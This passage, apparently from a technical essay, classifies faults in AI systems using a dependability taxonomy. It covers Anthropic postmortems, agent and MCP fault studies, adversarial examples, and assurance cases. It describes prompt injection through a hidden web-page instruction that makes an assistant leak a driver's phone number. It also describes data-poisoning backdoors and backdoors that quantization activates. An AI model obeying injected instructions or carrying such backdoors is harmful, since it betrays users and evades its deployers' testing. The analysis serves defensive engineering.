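The first and last columns do not distinguish the three bugs, but they still show that retraining Claude would not have been a sensible repair and that a customer could only check the answers or switch to another provider. Only the middle column gives Anthropic's engineers a reason to treat the bugs differently, and two of its entries are debatable.

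In the postmortem, Anthropic calls the second bug a misconfiguration, which suggests a wrong value for a setting that can still be changed in the finished runtime. But CrowdStrike's flawed configuration file counted as a development fault because the supplier had modified its own product. Anthropic both builds and operates its service, so the same argument could apply to this bug. The classification depends on whether engineers released the value as part of a new version or set it on servers already in use, which Anthropic does not specify in the postmortem.

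Investigators can attribute the compiler failure either to the compiler's bug, which had been dormant in an outside supplier's product, or to Anthropic's decision to delete the workaround. Both are development faults if the system boundary includes the compiler. The December 2024 conflict is a purer example of an interface mismatch, because Anthropic found that the compiler's switch to 32 bits was expected behaviour and that no component had violated its specification.

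### Claude Code in spring 2026

In April 2026, Anthropic explained another decline in quality. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* again found three separate causes, but this time they were in products built on the API, mainly Claude Code, and the API was unaffected.

On 4 March Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning from high to medium, because long pauses made the program seem frozen. In its own tests, quality fell only slightly and responses took much less time. Users disagreed with the change, and most of them never changed the default, so Anthropic reversed it on 7 April. On 26 March Anthropic introduced a change meant to clear the model's old reasoning once, after a session had been idle for an hour. A bug cleared it again on every later turn, which made Claude seem forgetful until Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April. On 16 April Anthropic added an instruction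 to the system prompt limiting the model to 25 words between tool calls and normally 100 in a final answer. A broader evaluation later showed a 3 per cent drop for two models, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction on 20 April.

For Claude Code, all three are development faults from maintenance, if they are faults. The clearing bug was a slip, which puts it in class 1 or 2. The other two were decisions, so they belong in class 3 or 4. The lower default could also count as a specification fault, since the program did what its developers intended but they had misjudged what users wanted. The API arguably had no fault, because it received valid settings and prompts and followed them. Tests of the API therefore could not have found the problem.

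The clearing bug passed human and automated code review, several kinds of test and the company's own daily use. It lay where Claude Code, the API and the model's reasoning function interact, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to find. When Anthropic later reran its automated reviewer on the faulty change with access to all the relevant repositories, Claude Opus 4.7 found the bug but Opus 4.6 did not. InfoQ (2026) adds that staff had been using different versions of the program from those the public used. It also describes an outside audit by Stella Laurenzo, who analysed 6,852 session files and concluded that Claude had shifted from researching a problem first to editing code first. Anthropic's account matches the symptoms but does not confirm every claim in the audit.

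The prompt instruction had passed several weeks of internal testing, and it caused damage in combination with other changes to the prompt. Anthropic now intends to run a broad set of evaluations for each model whenever someone changes Claude Code's system prompt, and to keep measuring the effect of individual lines. Programmers have long tested changes to code this way, and the incident is a good reason to classify such prompts with code.

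### Fault studies from phones to agents

Postmortems describe faults that a company chose to explain, so they are weak evidence of how common each kind is. Researchers have tried to count deployment faults since before chatbots arrived. *An Empirical Study on Deployment Faults of Deep Learning Based Mobile Applications* (2021) examined 304 faults that arose when developers put trained networks on phones. More recent studies concern agents and the tools they use.

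Shah and colleagues collected 13,602 problem reports and code changes from 40 popular agent projects on GitHub and studied a sample of 385. They sorted the faults into 34 types, 14 categories and four groups.

| Group | Faults | Largest category |
|---|---|---|
| Agent reasoning and control | 86 | Interaction with the language model (48) |
| Context and memory | 67 | Interpretation of inputs (59) |
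| Tools and integration | 62 | Access to shared resources such as files (21) |
| Infrastructure and reliability | 155 | Software dependencies and environment (72) |

How many of these faults sit at a boundary between components depends on what counts as a component. If only models, tools and outside services count, three of the 14 categories qualify, with 78 faults. Adding the categories for input formats, shared resources, software libraries and hardware platforms makes it seven categories with 245 faults, or 66 per cent of the total. The root causes give a similar picture. Conflicting data formats, changes in libraries, and unstable interfaces to models and outside services together account for 234 of the 361 causes, or 65 per cent. (The published counts add up to 370 faults and 361 causes, short of the 385 in the sample, so all these shares are approximate.)

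The most common category, with 72 faults, includes incompatible library versions and failed installations, which have little to do with language models. Some symptoms indicate their cause more reliably than others. Changes in libraries caused 26 of the 28 installation errors, while the difficulty of keeping track of an agent's state caused only half of the 24 cases in which an agent behaved strangely.

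The sample probably underrepresents silent faults like those Anthropic had. Developers can report a crash with its error message, but they may not notice when an agent has become slightly worse. Of the 385 items, 234 came from frameworks for building agents and only 37 from finished applications, which also skews the sample towards installation problems. In a survey of 145 developers, 83.8 per cent said the scheme covered the faults they had met, and some asked for more on coordination between agents. Only 47.8 per cent of those surveyed had at least a year's experience with agents.

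In *Real Faults in Model Context Protocol (MCP) Software*, Taraghi, Morovati and Khomh (2026) study faults in software that uses MCP, which Anthropic introduced in November 2024 as a standard way for applications to give models access to tools and data. An MCP *server* is a program that offers a tool, and a *client* inside the application connects to it. Taraghi and colleagues searched 279 projects with such servers and found 3,282 bug reports, of which 407 concerned the protocol. They sorted these 407 into five broad categories, and the practitioners they surveyed confirmed that all five occur in practice.

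Almost all of the 407 faults must involve a boundary in some way, because the protocol exists only to connect programs. The other 88 per cent of the bug reports suggest that most faults in these servers are ordinary programming errors, as Humbatova and colleagues found for training code. Among other measures, Taraghi and colleagues recommend checking every response against its agreed format and keeping log messages separate. Separating the logs helps because a server on the user's own computer can send its messages through the channel where programs normally print their logs. A stray log line then reaches the client as a malformed message, although both the logging code and the client work as designed.

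A third study makes the largest claims and has the weakest evidence. In *Compound AI System Reliability*, Paul and Nandy (2026) studied systems that combine several AI components and sorted 150 incidents into 23 failure modes according to the boundary where each failure began. They conclude that such systems fail in ways that their components do not. This result follows largely from their method, because they included only incidents in systems with at least two interacting AI components and their scheme assigns every failure to a boundary. Outsiders also cannot check 53 of the incidents, which come from unnamed companies.

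Paul and Nandy also tested protective measures by planting faults in one system with six components. Combining three or more measures cut the average repair time by 71 per cent, from 28.7 minutes with unstructured monitoring alone to 8.4 minutes. They call that baseline naive, and the planted faults came from their own list, so there is little reason to expect the same gain elsewhere.

One of their examples does not work as they describe it. A threshold of 0.85 supposedly became 0.85000000000000001 when passed between two programs, after which a strict equality test failed and 23 per cent of the results disappeared. But the usual 64-bit number format in both programming languages stores these two decimals as the same number, so the test would succeed. Something else may have gone wrong, or the programs may have compared the numbers as text.

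Another of their incidents is more plausible and shows how the boundary argument applies to a search index. A company's assistant found documents by converting documents and questions into lists of numbers and comparing them. A scheduled job rebuilt the index with a new conversion model, but the assistant still converted questions with the old one. The average similarity between questions and documents fell from 0.78 to 0.41. The search still returned its usual number of documents, and the language model wrote fluent answers from irrelevant text for nine days, until a user complained. For the language model, the irrelevant documents were an interaction fault. For the whole assistant, the rebuild was maintenance and the mismatch was a development fault. The company could have caught the mismatch by requiring the index and the question converter to carry the same version number.

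## Malicious inputs and faults planted during training

Almost all the faults described so far came from people who wanted the system to work, whereas an attacker wants it to fail. Avizienis and colleagues call a malicious external fault an *attack*, and they list three goals for malicious faults: to disrupt or halt a service, to reach confidential information, and to modify the system improperly. An attack succeeds through a vulnerability, an internal fault that lets the external one do harm. In the earlier example of the exploit and the unchecked buffer, both faults were easy to classify. When the target is a learned component, the attack is usually still easy to classify, but researchers disagree about how to classify the vulnerability.

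### Adversarial examples

An *adversarial example* is an input that somebody has changed slightly to make a model get it wrong. In a picture, the change can be too small for a person to notice. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a report for the American standards institute NIST, cites cases in which networks mistook altered stop signs for speed limit signs. For the traffic-sign recogniser, such a picture is a malicious interaction fault in class 24 or 25, like the exploit.

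Tiny changes can have a large effect because a network adds up many numbers. A picture in the CIFAR-10 collection has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 numbers. Suppose a neuron gives each number a weight of 0.05 or −0.05, and an attacker may move each number by 8/255 of the full brightness range. If every change pushes the total in the same direction, the total moves by

3,072 × 0.05 × 8/255 ≈ 4.8

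Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out, typically moving the output by √3,072 × 0.05 × 8/255, or about 0.09. Testing with noisy pictures can therefore miss the weakness completely. But this arithmetic doesn't explain why training produces weights that an attacker can exploit.

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that the network has learned real patterns that people cannot see. They define a *feature* as a function f that turns a picture x into a number. With two classes, the right answer y is +1 or −1. A feature is *useful* if it agrees with the right answer on average:

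average of y · f(x) ≥ ρ, for some ρ above zero

It is *robustly useful* if it still agrees after the attacker has made the worst permitted change δ to each picture:

average of the lowest possible y · f(x + δ) ≥ γ, for some γ above zero

Suppose the shape of the digits on a sign has an average of 0.9, and the attacker can lower that average by 0.1. The shape is a robust feature because its average stays positive, at 0.8. A faint texture has an average of 0.6, but the attacker can lower it by 1.0, to −0.4, which makes the texture point to the wrong sign. Ordinary training rewards the network for using both features because both improve its accuracy on unaltered pictures.

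To test this, Ilyas and colleagues altered each training picture in CIFAR-10 until a trained network misclassified it, then labelled it with the wrong class the network had given. A typical picture still looked like a dog to a person but was labelled "cat". They trained a new network on these pictures and tested it on ordinary ones. It classified 63.3 per cent correctly when the wrong classes had been picked at random, and 43.7 per cent when each class always received the same wrong label. Guessing would give 10 per cent, and normal training gave 95.3. The new network had learned something true about cats from altered pictures of dogs, so the alterations must have contained patterns that real cats share.

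This also explains why an attack on one network often works on another, since both have learned the same patterns.

### Bugs in a single network

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, found alterations that fool one network but rarely fool others. He trained ten additional networks from different random starting points and searched for changes that fooled his target network but not the other ten. These changes fooled the target in 98.6 per cent of attempts and a newly trained network in only 0.8 per cent, compared with a transfer rate of 52.1 per cent for the ordinary attack. When he repeated the relabelling experiment with his own alterations, a network trained on the relabelled pictures classified only 2.5 per cent of ordinary pictures correctly.

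He also constructed a task without any fragile patterns. The network has to tell all-black pictures from all-white ones, with a little noise in the pixels and 10 per cent of the labels wrong. A simple robust classifier exists for this task. But one network was trained until it matched 99.9 per cent of its 10,000 labels, including the wrong ones, and it could then be made to change its answer on almost every test picture by alterations about ninety times smaller than the simple classifier could withstand. Stopping the training early gave a robust network. In this case an engineer can identify the mistake, which was training the network until it memorised bad labels.

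Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Discussion and Author Responses*, replied that they had never meant to rule out bugs, only to argue that the useful but fragile patterns would remain even if every bug were repaired. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, objected that in the experiment with random labels, the alterations could have contained faint traces of visible features. He attributed at least 23.5 percentage points of the 88 per cent accuracy to these traces. The version with fixed labels is much less open to this objection because its visible shapes point to the wrong class.

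The two sides therefore agreed that both kinds of adversarial example exist. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, measured how common each kind is. They attacked one network and tested the altered pictures on four others that differed only in their random seed. If a picture barely affected the other four, they counted it as a bug of the attacked network. Under the loosest of their three thresholds, bugs made up 39.6 per cent of successful attacks when each colour value could change by up to 3/255. The share fell to 14.5 per cent at 5/255 and 0.2 per cent at 8/255. When larger changes were allowed, the attack mostly used patterns in the data.

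The two kinds also respond to different remedies. A training method that makes a network less sensitive to small changes in its weights reduced the share of bugs at 3/255 from 39.6 to 16.2 per cent, but left the fragile patterns just as easy to exploit. *Adversarial training*, which trains the network on altered pictures, made the fragile patterns about four times harder to exploit. Crawford and colleagues caution that there is probably no clear boundary between the two kinds, and that their measure works only where networks with different seeds learn much the same thing.

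Another explanation for adversarial examples is *superposition*, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so their directions overlap. If three features lie in a plane at 120° to each other, each pair overlaps by cos 120° = −0.5, so strengthening one by 1 weakens each of the others by 0.5. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) reports about twice as much overlap in non-robust models as in robust ones. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) connects this with the account of Ilyas and colleagues, arguing that adversarial training discards fragile features, so the network has fewer to store and they overlap less. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) accepts that vulnerability to adversarial examples has several causes.

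### Where the vulnerability lies

| Explanation | Vulnerability | Likely class |
|---|---|---|
| Fragile patterns | A requirement for accuracy alone, which permits patterns that people cannot see | Specification fault |
| Bugs in one network | The weights, or the training that produced them | Development fault |
| Overlapping features | A network that stores more features than it can keep apart | Development fault, or a performance insufficiency |

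The first row is the most debatable, because the fragile patterns hold in unaltered pictures and a network that uses them does exactly what its training rewards. Ilyas and colleagues therefore treat the weakness as a conflict with human judgement: what predicts the label differs from what people consider the same picture. But the recogniser is meant to show the limit that a driver would read on the sign, so the conflict is a fault in the specification, even if nobody could have described the patterns in advance.

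The training data contribute to the vulnerability, but repairing them is not enough to remove it. Ilyas and colleagues built a cleaned training set that mainly contained the features of a robust network, and ordinary training on it produced a more robust network. Crawford and colleagues repeated this, and with changes of 3/255 the new network classified 42.2 per cent of altered pictures correctly, compared with 3.7 per cent after ordinary training on the original data. With changes of 8/255, however, it classified only 2.0 per cent correctly, compared with 61.6 per cent for an adversarially trained network. Crawford and colleagues found that the new network had again learned fragile patterns from the cleaned pictures.

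Avizienis and colleagues provide a more practical test. A system's dependability and security specification should name the classes of faults that its makers expect, and leaving one out is itself a fault. If the recogniser's manufacturer never considered altered pictures, the omission is a specification fault. But the manufacturer may have considered them and deliberately chosen a network that handles them less well. Crawford and colleagues report that adversarial training reduced accuracy on ordinary pictures from 94.1 to 87.8 per cent and raised accuracy on pictures with changes of 3/255 from 3.7 to 83.2 per cent. A manufacturer that forgoes this training to keep the higher accuracy on ordinary pictures makes a deliberate, nonmalicious choice, which belongs in class 3 or 4 if it turns out to be wrong.

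The cause also affects whether redundancy helps. Requiring two networks trained with different seeds to agree would stop most of Nakkiran's bugs, but about half of the ordinary attacks would fool both networks. An attacker who knows about the second network can also design a picture to fool both.

### Prompt injection

Language models have a similar weakness called *prompt injection*, in which an attacker puts instructions in the text that a model reads and the model follows them. The attack is *indirect* if the attacker hides the instructions in a web page, email or document that the model reads while working for somebody else.

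Suppose a driver asks the car manufacturer's chat assistant for the right tyre pressure, and the assistant consults a website. The page contains a hidden instruction to recommend a particular garage and send it the driver's telephone number, and the assistant does both. The hidden instruction is a malicious interaction fault. The driver did nothing wrong, and the search tool worked as intended. The vulnerability that the instruction exploited could be in the weights, the deployment wrapper or the specification.

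The argument for locating the fault in the weights is that another model might have ignored the same line. Developers can train a model to distrust instructions in retrieved text, and if training can reduce the problem, it makes sense to look for the fault in what training produces. However, an error rate is less informative here than it is for snowy signs, because an attacker can keep trying. Suppose the model obeys one hidden instruction in 1,000. If attempts are independent, an attacker who tries 1,000 different wordings has about a 63 per cent chance (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) that at least one works, and can then reuse that wording.

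The case for the wrapper starts with the chat template, which puts the web page into the same text as the system prompt and the driver's question. Database programmers solved a similar problem by sending commands and data separately, so that a database cannot execute a customer's name as a command. A language model, however, receives both in the same sequence of tokens. The template's markers show where the web page begins, but they cannot force the model to treat the page only as information. The wrapper can still refuse to send any message after the assistant has read an outside page, or ask the driver first.

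The specification may also be at fault. Avizienis and colleagues treat a security policy as part of a system's specification. When something harmful happens, either the system broke the policy or the policy failed to describe what people needed. If the assistant's specification tells it to follow instructions and use web pages but never says whose instructions count, the assistant arguably met the specification.

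The missing rule is hard to write. "Never follow instructions in retrieved text" would be too strict, because a driver who asks the assistant to reset the tyre warning wants it to follow the steps in the manual. The same sentence can be an instruction or data, depending on what the driver asked for. A workable policy has to state which sources may cause which actions.

These placements are compatible, and the garage example needs more than one of them. If the rule is that no web page may cause the car to send a message, a wrapper that sends the number anyway has an ordinary development fault. Engineers can correct it and check the repair without knowing about the model's weights. But the wrapper can do little about the recommendation, which looks like any other answer, so the developers have to rely on the model for that part. Vassilev and colleagues note that widely used learning algorithms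 have no security proofs and that defences are mostly empirical, so new attacks may defeat them. This is a good reason to use the wrapper to protect against the most harmful actions, even though every such restriction makes the assistant less useful.

### Poisoning and backdoors

An attacker can also act before release. In *data poisoning*, the attacker adds or changes training examples, and in *model poisoning*, the weights. One possible result is a *backdoor*, which makes a model misbehave when its input contains a certain *trigger* and behave normally otherwise. For example, a backdoor might make the recogniser read any sign with a small yellow square as 80.

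The 2004 taxonomy by Avizienis and colleagues puts Trojan horses, logic bombs and trapdoors among malicious development faults, in classes 5 and 6. A Trojan horse is a program with a hidden harmful function, a logic bomb does nothing until some condition occurs, and a trapdoor gives its author a secret way past the protections. A backdoor in the weights resembles all three, and because weights count as software, it belongs in class 5. It is also a deliberately created vulnerability. The sign with the yellow square is the activation pattern. If the attacker put the square there, the square is also a malicious interaction fault, but a child's sticker of the right colour would have the same effect without malice.

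A backdoor stays dormant unless its trigger is present, so the recogniser's accuracy on the 100,000 test signs will not reveal one if none of the signs has a yellow square. Checking labels may not help either. Nakkiran points out that the relabelling experiment implies a form of poisoning in which every label is correct. An attacker who imperceptibly altered all the CIFAR-10 training pictures could make the resulting network assign pictures to the preceding class in the list, such as "bird" for a cat, 43.7 per cent of the time. A second labeller would catch a snowy 30 sign labelled "80" but would find nothing wrong with these pictures' labels.

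The taxonomy fits less well when the attacker is outside the development team. Avizienis and colleagues include malicious developers in the development environment, but they list intruders only in the environment of a system in use. Somebody who publishes poisoned pictures on the web, where the manufacturer later collects them, is not a developer of the recogniser and may never interact with the finished product. This person is an intruder in the usual sense to the training pipeline, which is already in use, and the pictures are an attack on it. The pipeline is vulnerable because it accepts pictures from unknown people without an adequate check. For the recogniser, the result is still a malicious development fault, even though everyone on the development team was honest.

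### Backdoors that conversion activates

Some backdoors depend on someone other than the attacker converting the model's weights to lower precision. The rounding is predictable, so the attacker can choose weights that make the model behave well before conversion and badly afterwards.

*Qu-ANTI-zation* (2021) planted a backdoor in image classifiers that became more effective when their weights were converted to lower precision. On CIFAR-10, the trigger worked in 9 to 29 per cent of cases at full precision and in 96 to 100 per cent at four bits per weight. The attack did not reduce accuracy on ordinary test pictures. *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks* (2026) repeated the attack and reported a success rate above 90 per cent at eight bits.

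These attacks still need a trigger in the input. *Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models* (2026) describes a version in which quantization itself is the trigger, so the model misbehaves without any special prompt. An evaluation that runs only the original weights cannot reveal this behaviour. This case does not fit the usual pairing of an attack with a vulnerability, because nobody attacks the system during use. The deployer and the user act without malice, and the only malicious fault was introduced during development.

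The definition of activation does not quite cover conversion, which replaces the network's weights rather than giving it an input. The original weights may never produce an error. But Avizienis and colleagues allow the chain from fault to failure to pass through "the creation or modification of a system", and conversion modifies the system. On this reading, the attacker's weights contain the original fault, and a correctly working converter turns it into an active one.

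The planted fault belongs in class 5 on the basis of its objective, because the attacker knew how the converter rounds and designed the weights around it. The case also resembles an interface mismatch, since the weights and the converter may each pass their own tests and the problem appears only when the deployer combines them. It differs because a mismatch comes from assumptions that nobody compared.

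A deployer who tests only the original weights makes a separate mistake by accepting a new version that nobody has tested. This is a nonmalicious development fault, and it has become harder to excuse since 2021. Testing the converted weights will expose misbehaviour that needs no further trigger, provided the tests cover the affected behaviour, but will probably miss a backdoor that also needs a trigger such as a yellow square.

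Conversion does not reliably remove ordinary backdoors either, although engineers commonly use it for that purpose. *TrojanMaxxing* (2026) planted backdoors in models that process both pictures and text, then converted the models and tested each on 50 examples. In PaliGemma, the backdoor still worked 96 per cent of the time after conversion to four bits. Where conversion did remove a backdoor, it also ruined the model's answers to ordinary inputs.

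### NIST's taxonomy of attacks

Vassilev and colleagues sort attacks by what the attacker does. Their report, numbered AI 100-2, first separates predictive systems, such as the recogniser, from generative ones, such as the chat assistant. It then asks at which stage of the life cycle the attack takes place, what the attacker wants, what the attacker can control and how much the attacker knows. The possible goals for a predictive system are to disrupt its availability, violate its integrity or compromise privacy, which roughly match the three goals in the 2004 taxonomy. For generative systems there is a fourth, misuse, in which somebody gets round the restrictions on what a model may do. The index lists indirect prompt injection under availability, integrity and privacy. (The publication page for NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) reports an error on one page of that index.)

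To compare the two schemes, suppose an attacker poisons the training photographs so that the recogniser reads any speed-limit sign with a yellow square as 80, and later puts a yellow square on a 30 sign.

| Question | NIST taxonomy | 2004 taxonomy |
|---|---|---|
| What is there to classify? | One attack, backdoor poisoning | Two faults, the backdoor and the altered sign |
| When does it happen? | The attacker needs access at training and at deployment | The backdoor dates from development, the altered sign from use |
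| What is the purpose? | To violate integrity | Both faults are malicious |
| What must the attacker control? | Training data and test data | No such question |
| What if nobody meant any harm? | Outside its scope | The same two faults, now nonmalicious |

The timing and the malice are the same in both schemes, and in both the attacker had to act twice. Vassilev and colleagues call backdoor attacks the only attacks in the literature that require control of both training and test data. NIST treats poisoning the photographs and marking the sign as parts of a single plan, whereas the 2004 taxonomy separates them because different people can prevent them, at different times.

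The larger difference appears when there is no attacker. Suppose the photographers took most of their pictures of 80 signs in a depot that marks its stock with yellow stickers, so the network learns to associate yellow with 80. If a child then puts a yellow sticker on a 30 sign, the recogniser fails in the same way, but Vassilev and colleagues exclude flaws that cause failures without an adversary. In the 2004 taxonomy, the learned association moves from class 5 to class 1 or 2. The repair is still to retrain the network on better photographs.

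A manufacturer can use NIST's questions about an attacker's access and knowledge to decide whom to keep away from the photographs, the training code and the weights. Avizienis and colleagues record only that a fault is malicious, so their scheme does not distinguish an attacker who can alter a few pictures on the web from one who can rewrite the weights. The manufacturer needs very different protection against the two.

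## How fault classes are used in an assurance case

An *assurance case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe or dependable in a stated use. The maker of the traffic-sign recogniser might write one before selling the car. Fault classes matter here because they largely determine which protection works, who has to provide it, what evidence shows that it works and which tests engineers must repeat after a change.

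### Four means against faults

Avizienis and colleagues name four means of making a system dependable:

- *Fault prevention* keeps faults from arising, for example through coding rules.
- *Fault removal* finds and corrects existing faults through reviews, tests and repairs.
- *Fault tolerance* keeps a fault from causing a failure, as when the score filter requires the same reading from several frames.
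- *Fault forecasting* estimates how many faults remain, how often they will cause failures and how bad the consequences will be.

Engineers can remove some faults, such as a bug in the cropping code, but not others, such as lightning. Forecasting failures works well for parts that wear out, because past failure rates predict future ones. It works less well for a programming bug, because its failure rate depends on how often the conditions that trigger it occur in use.

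| Part | Fault | Means | Who must act | Evidence that counts | Test again after the repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Misreadings share a condition, such as snow (development fault) | Removal | Developers who train the network | Error rate on a separate set of snowy signs | Everything that depends on the network's answers |
| Weights | Misreadings have nothing in common (functional insufficiency) | Forecasting and tolerance | Engineers of the whole car | Error rate on signs typical of the road, and tests of an independent check | The independent check |
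| Pipeline | Wrong labels (development fault) | Prevention and removal | Team that manages the data | Share of labels on which two labellers disagree | The retrained network |
| Pipeline | Worn processor in the training cluster (physical fault) | Tolerance | Operators of the cluster | Same result when a sound processor repeats the step | Weights trained since the last good check |
| Wrapper | Missing division by 255 (interface mismatch) | Removal | Engineers who join the parts | Comparison of both specifications, and tests with real camera pictures | The assembled recogniser |
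| Wrapper | Garage sets the wrong unit (configuration fault) | Prevention and tolerance | Manufacturer, which designs the setting | Tests in which the software rejects a wrong unit | The settings menu |

The two rows for the weights concern the same file, but the faults need different people and evidence to address them. Scattered misreadings may persist however often a team retrains, but the snow errors are a correctable fault that stays in the car if the team accepts them as statistical. In the last row, the garage makes the mistake but the manufacturer is better placed to prevent it, so the party at fault may not be the one that must act.

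### An argument for the sign recogniser

Suppose the car's speed assistant follows the dashboard. The manufacturer wants to show that, in one country, the recogniser will display a wrong limit at most once in 100 hours of driving. Its engineers add a check that discards any reading more than 20 km/h away from the limit on the car's map. (A stricter check would reject too many of the lower limits at roadworks.) The argument has five claims:

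1. The requirements cover the country's speed-limit signs and its usual weather. The evidence is the official catalogue of signs and records of test drives.
2. The input processing gives the network pictures in the format used in training. The evidence is a comparison of the two specifications and a test with real camera pictures by day and night.
3. Given such pictures, the network misreads about 0.8 per cent of signs. The evidence is the test of 100,000 signs, of which it misread 800.
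4. The map check lets through about 1 per cent of these misreadings. In the same test, it let through eight of the 800.
5. The car meets about one sign a minute. The evidence comes from test drives.

Together the claims give

60 × 0.008 × 0.01 = 0.0048 wrong limits an hour

or one in about 208 hours. Eight is a small number, and luck may have kept it low. The usual 95 per cent confidence interval for a count of eight reaches about 16, which would mean one wrong limit in 104 hours, so the recogniser still meets the target, though only just.

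Claim 1 addresses specification faults, claim 2 addresses bugs and mismatches in the wrapper, and claim 3 addresses faults in the weights and the pipeline. Claim 4 covers tolerance of any remaining faults. The forecast depends on the sign frequency in claim 5, which is an assumption about use. A full case would also cover worn hardware, attackers and garages.

### Changing one thing at a time

The table shows which claims the existing evidence still supports when the manufacturer changes only the weights, only the input processing or only the country of sale.

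| Claim | New weights | New input processing | New country |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Requirements cover signs and weather | Keeps it | Keeps it | Loses it |
| 2. Pictures have the training format | Keeps it if training used the same format | Loses it | Keeps it |
| 3. Network misreads 0.8% | Loses it | Loses it, unless the pictures are identical | Loses it |
| 4. Map check lets through 1% | Loses it | Loses it, unless the pictures are identical | Loses it |
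| 5. One sign a minute | Keeps it | Keeps it | Loses it |

**New weights.** Suppose the developers retrain the network and it now misreads only 500 of the test signs. The old network mostly confused 30 with 80, which the map check catches. The new one more often confuses 60 with 80, a difference the check permits, so 25 of its 500 misreadings get through. That gives 60 × 25/100,000 = 0.015 wrong limits an hour, or about one every 67 hours. The new network is more accurate, but the recogniser now misses its target. A team that repeated only the accuracy test because the map check's code had not changed would not notice.

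**New input processing.** Suppose a supplier delivers faster cropping code that scales pictures slightly differently. The weights are unchanged, but the evidence for claim 3 came from pictures that the old code prepared. If the team stores its test signs as finished crops and reruns the test on them, it will find the same 800 misreadings, because the new code never ran. The test has to start from the raw camera pictures. The team can skip the rerun if the new code turns every raw test picture into exactly the same crop as the old code did, because the network should then give the same answers. It can't skip the rerun after retraining, which is meant to change the answers.

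Moving to a new country changes nothing in the car, assuming it already holds both maps, but four of the five claims lose their evidence. The new country may have different signs, worse weather and an older map. If the car also passes two signs a minute there instead of one, the rate of wrong limits doubles even if everything else stays equal. A team that recorded separate error rates for daylight and night rain can still use them by weighting them by the new country's mix of conditions, as long as the signs look alike.

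Khlaaf wants developers of all kinds of AI systems to state such limits of use explicitly. She borrows a term from automated driving, the *operational design domain*, which describes the specific conditions in which a system is designed to behave properly. If the recogniser's domain names the country, selling it in another country clearly requires a new argument. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, likewise hold that evidence expires when the model, its document collection or its tools change, or when the operating conditions change materially.

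### Guards around learned components

The map check reduces wrong limits from 0.48 an hour to 0.0048, and engineers can verify its code without understanding the weights. In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (2024, revised 2025), Bloomfield and Rushby make this kind of protection their main strategy for learned components.

Bloomfield and Rushby begin with how much confidence a critical system needs, typically fewer than one failure in a billion demands. Testing alone cannot establish such a rate. Showing it with 95 per cent confidence would take about three billion independent tests without a failure, because (1 − 10⁻⁹)ⁿ falls to 0.05 when *n* is about three billion. At one road sign a minute, that is about 5,700 years of continuous driving. In aircraft and similar systems, engineers get the remaining confidence from a nearly complete understanding of how the system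 works. Bloomfield and Rushby consider this infeasible for learned components, because developers arrive at the behaviour by experiment, from a limited set of examples, and cannot follow the inner workings in detail.

*Fault avoidance*, which roughly covers prevention and removal, therefore cannot be the main strategy. Simpler components should guard the learned one while it runs, with several layers of guards in case any one fails. If a guard cannot restore correct service, it should at least steer the system into a safe failure, as when a failed train stops. For the recogniser, a safe failure is a blank dashboard rather than a false "80". The method requires a clear statement of what counts as wrong, because a guard cannot detect errors without one.

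Bloomfield and Rushby contrast this with the *trustworthiness perspective*, in which assurance comes from the model itself, through careful training, fine-tuning, internal safeguards and automated examination. They object that its supporters often fail to assess realistically how much harm is possible and how much confidence is needed. They accept that both perspectives have merit and place assurance cases on a spectrum between them, according to how much each case relies on the model. The recogniser's case is somewhere in the middle, because it relies on both the network's error rate and the map check.

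A guard may also need to perceive the road, because the map cannot show a temporary speed limit that workers put up this morning, and a guard against collisions has to detect other vehicles. Bloomfield and Rushby concede that such guards are hard to build without learned perception. They suggest guarding each learned guard with a simpler or different component, until the last layer is conventional software.

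This works only as far as the layers fail on different inputs. If two networks each misread 0.8 per cent of signs independently, they would both misread about six of the 100,000 test signs. But the two networks with different random seeds in the earlier example both misread 300. Pan and colleagues warn against multiplying the reliabilities of AI components unless there is evidence that they fail independently.

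Bloomfield and Rushby compare their method with older ways of using commercial off-the-shelf software and "software of uncertain pedigree" in critical systems. A buyer who doesn't know how a program was developed cannot use its development records as evidence, so the buyer surrounds it with checks. The comparison is good on this point, but better records help less with learned components than they did with off-the-shelf software. The supplier of an ordinary program could in principle hand over the source code, and a reviewer could then trace a bug to a line, whereas a reviewer who has all of a network's weights and training data would still be unable to explain most of its misreadings.

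*AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) calls the alignment of opaque models an intractable problem and argues that engineers should pursue "safe use of AI" instead of "safe AI". This is convincing for a car, where engineers can say what a wrong limit is, but less convincing for a general assistant that writes letters or software. As Bloomfield and Rushby note, correctness is hard to specify and check in such work. If nobody can write down what the guard should reject, developers have to rely more on the model, even if the evidence for its good behaviour is weak.

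### Accidents without a faulty component

A more basic objection is that accidents can happen when every component works. Bloomfield and Rushby call these *system failures* and trace the idea to Charles Perrow's "normal accidents". Shaw retells an example that Nancy Leveson described forty years ago. A computer controlling a chemical reactor was required to leave all controlled variables unchanged if a fault occurred. A fault occurred just after the computer had opened a valve to add catalyst. The engineers had used "controlled variables" to mean the temperature and pressure, but the programmers had taken it to mean software values such as the valve setting. The computer therefore left the valve open, and the reactor overheated.

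The same can happen to the recogniser. Suppose the car leaves a motorway by an exit with a limit of 60, and the camera picks up an 80 sign meant for the main carriageway. The network reads the sign correctly, the map check allows a difference of 20, the dashboard shows "80", and the speed assistant accelerates. Every component has met its requirements, and the accuracy test would count the reading as a success.

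In a *failure modes and effects analysis* (FMEA), engineers list the ways each part can fail and trace the effects. The method comes from hardware, where parts fail at random and at measurable rates, and it does not cover failures that emerge from the whole system. Khlaaf objects to using FMEA for AI for these reasons. She also separates safety from meeting the designers' intent, because a system can meet that intent and still harm somebody.

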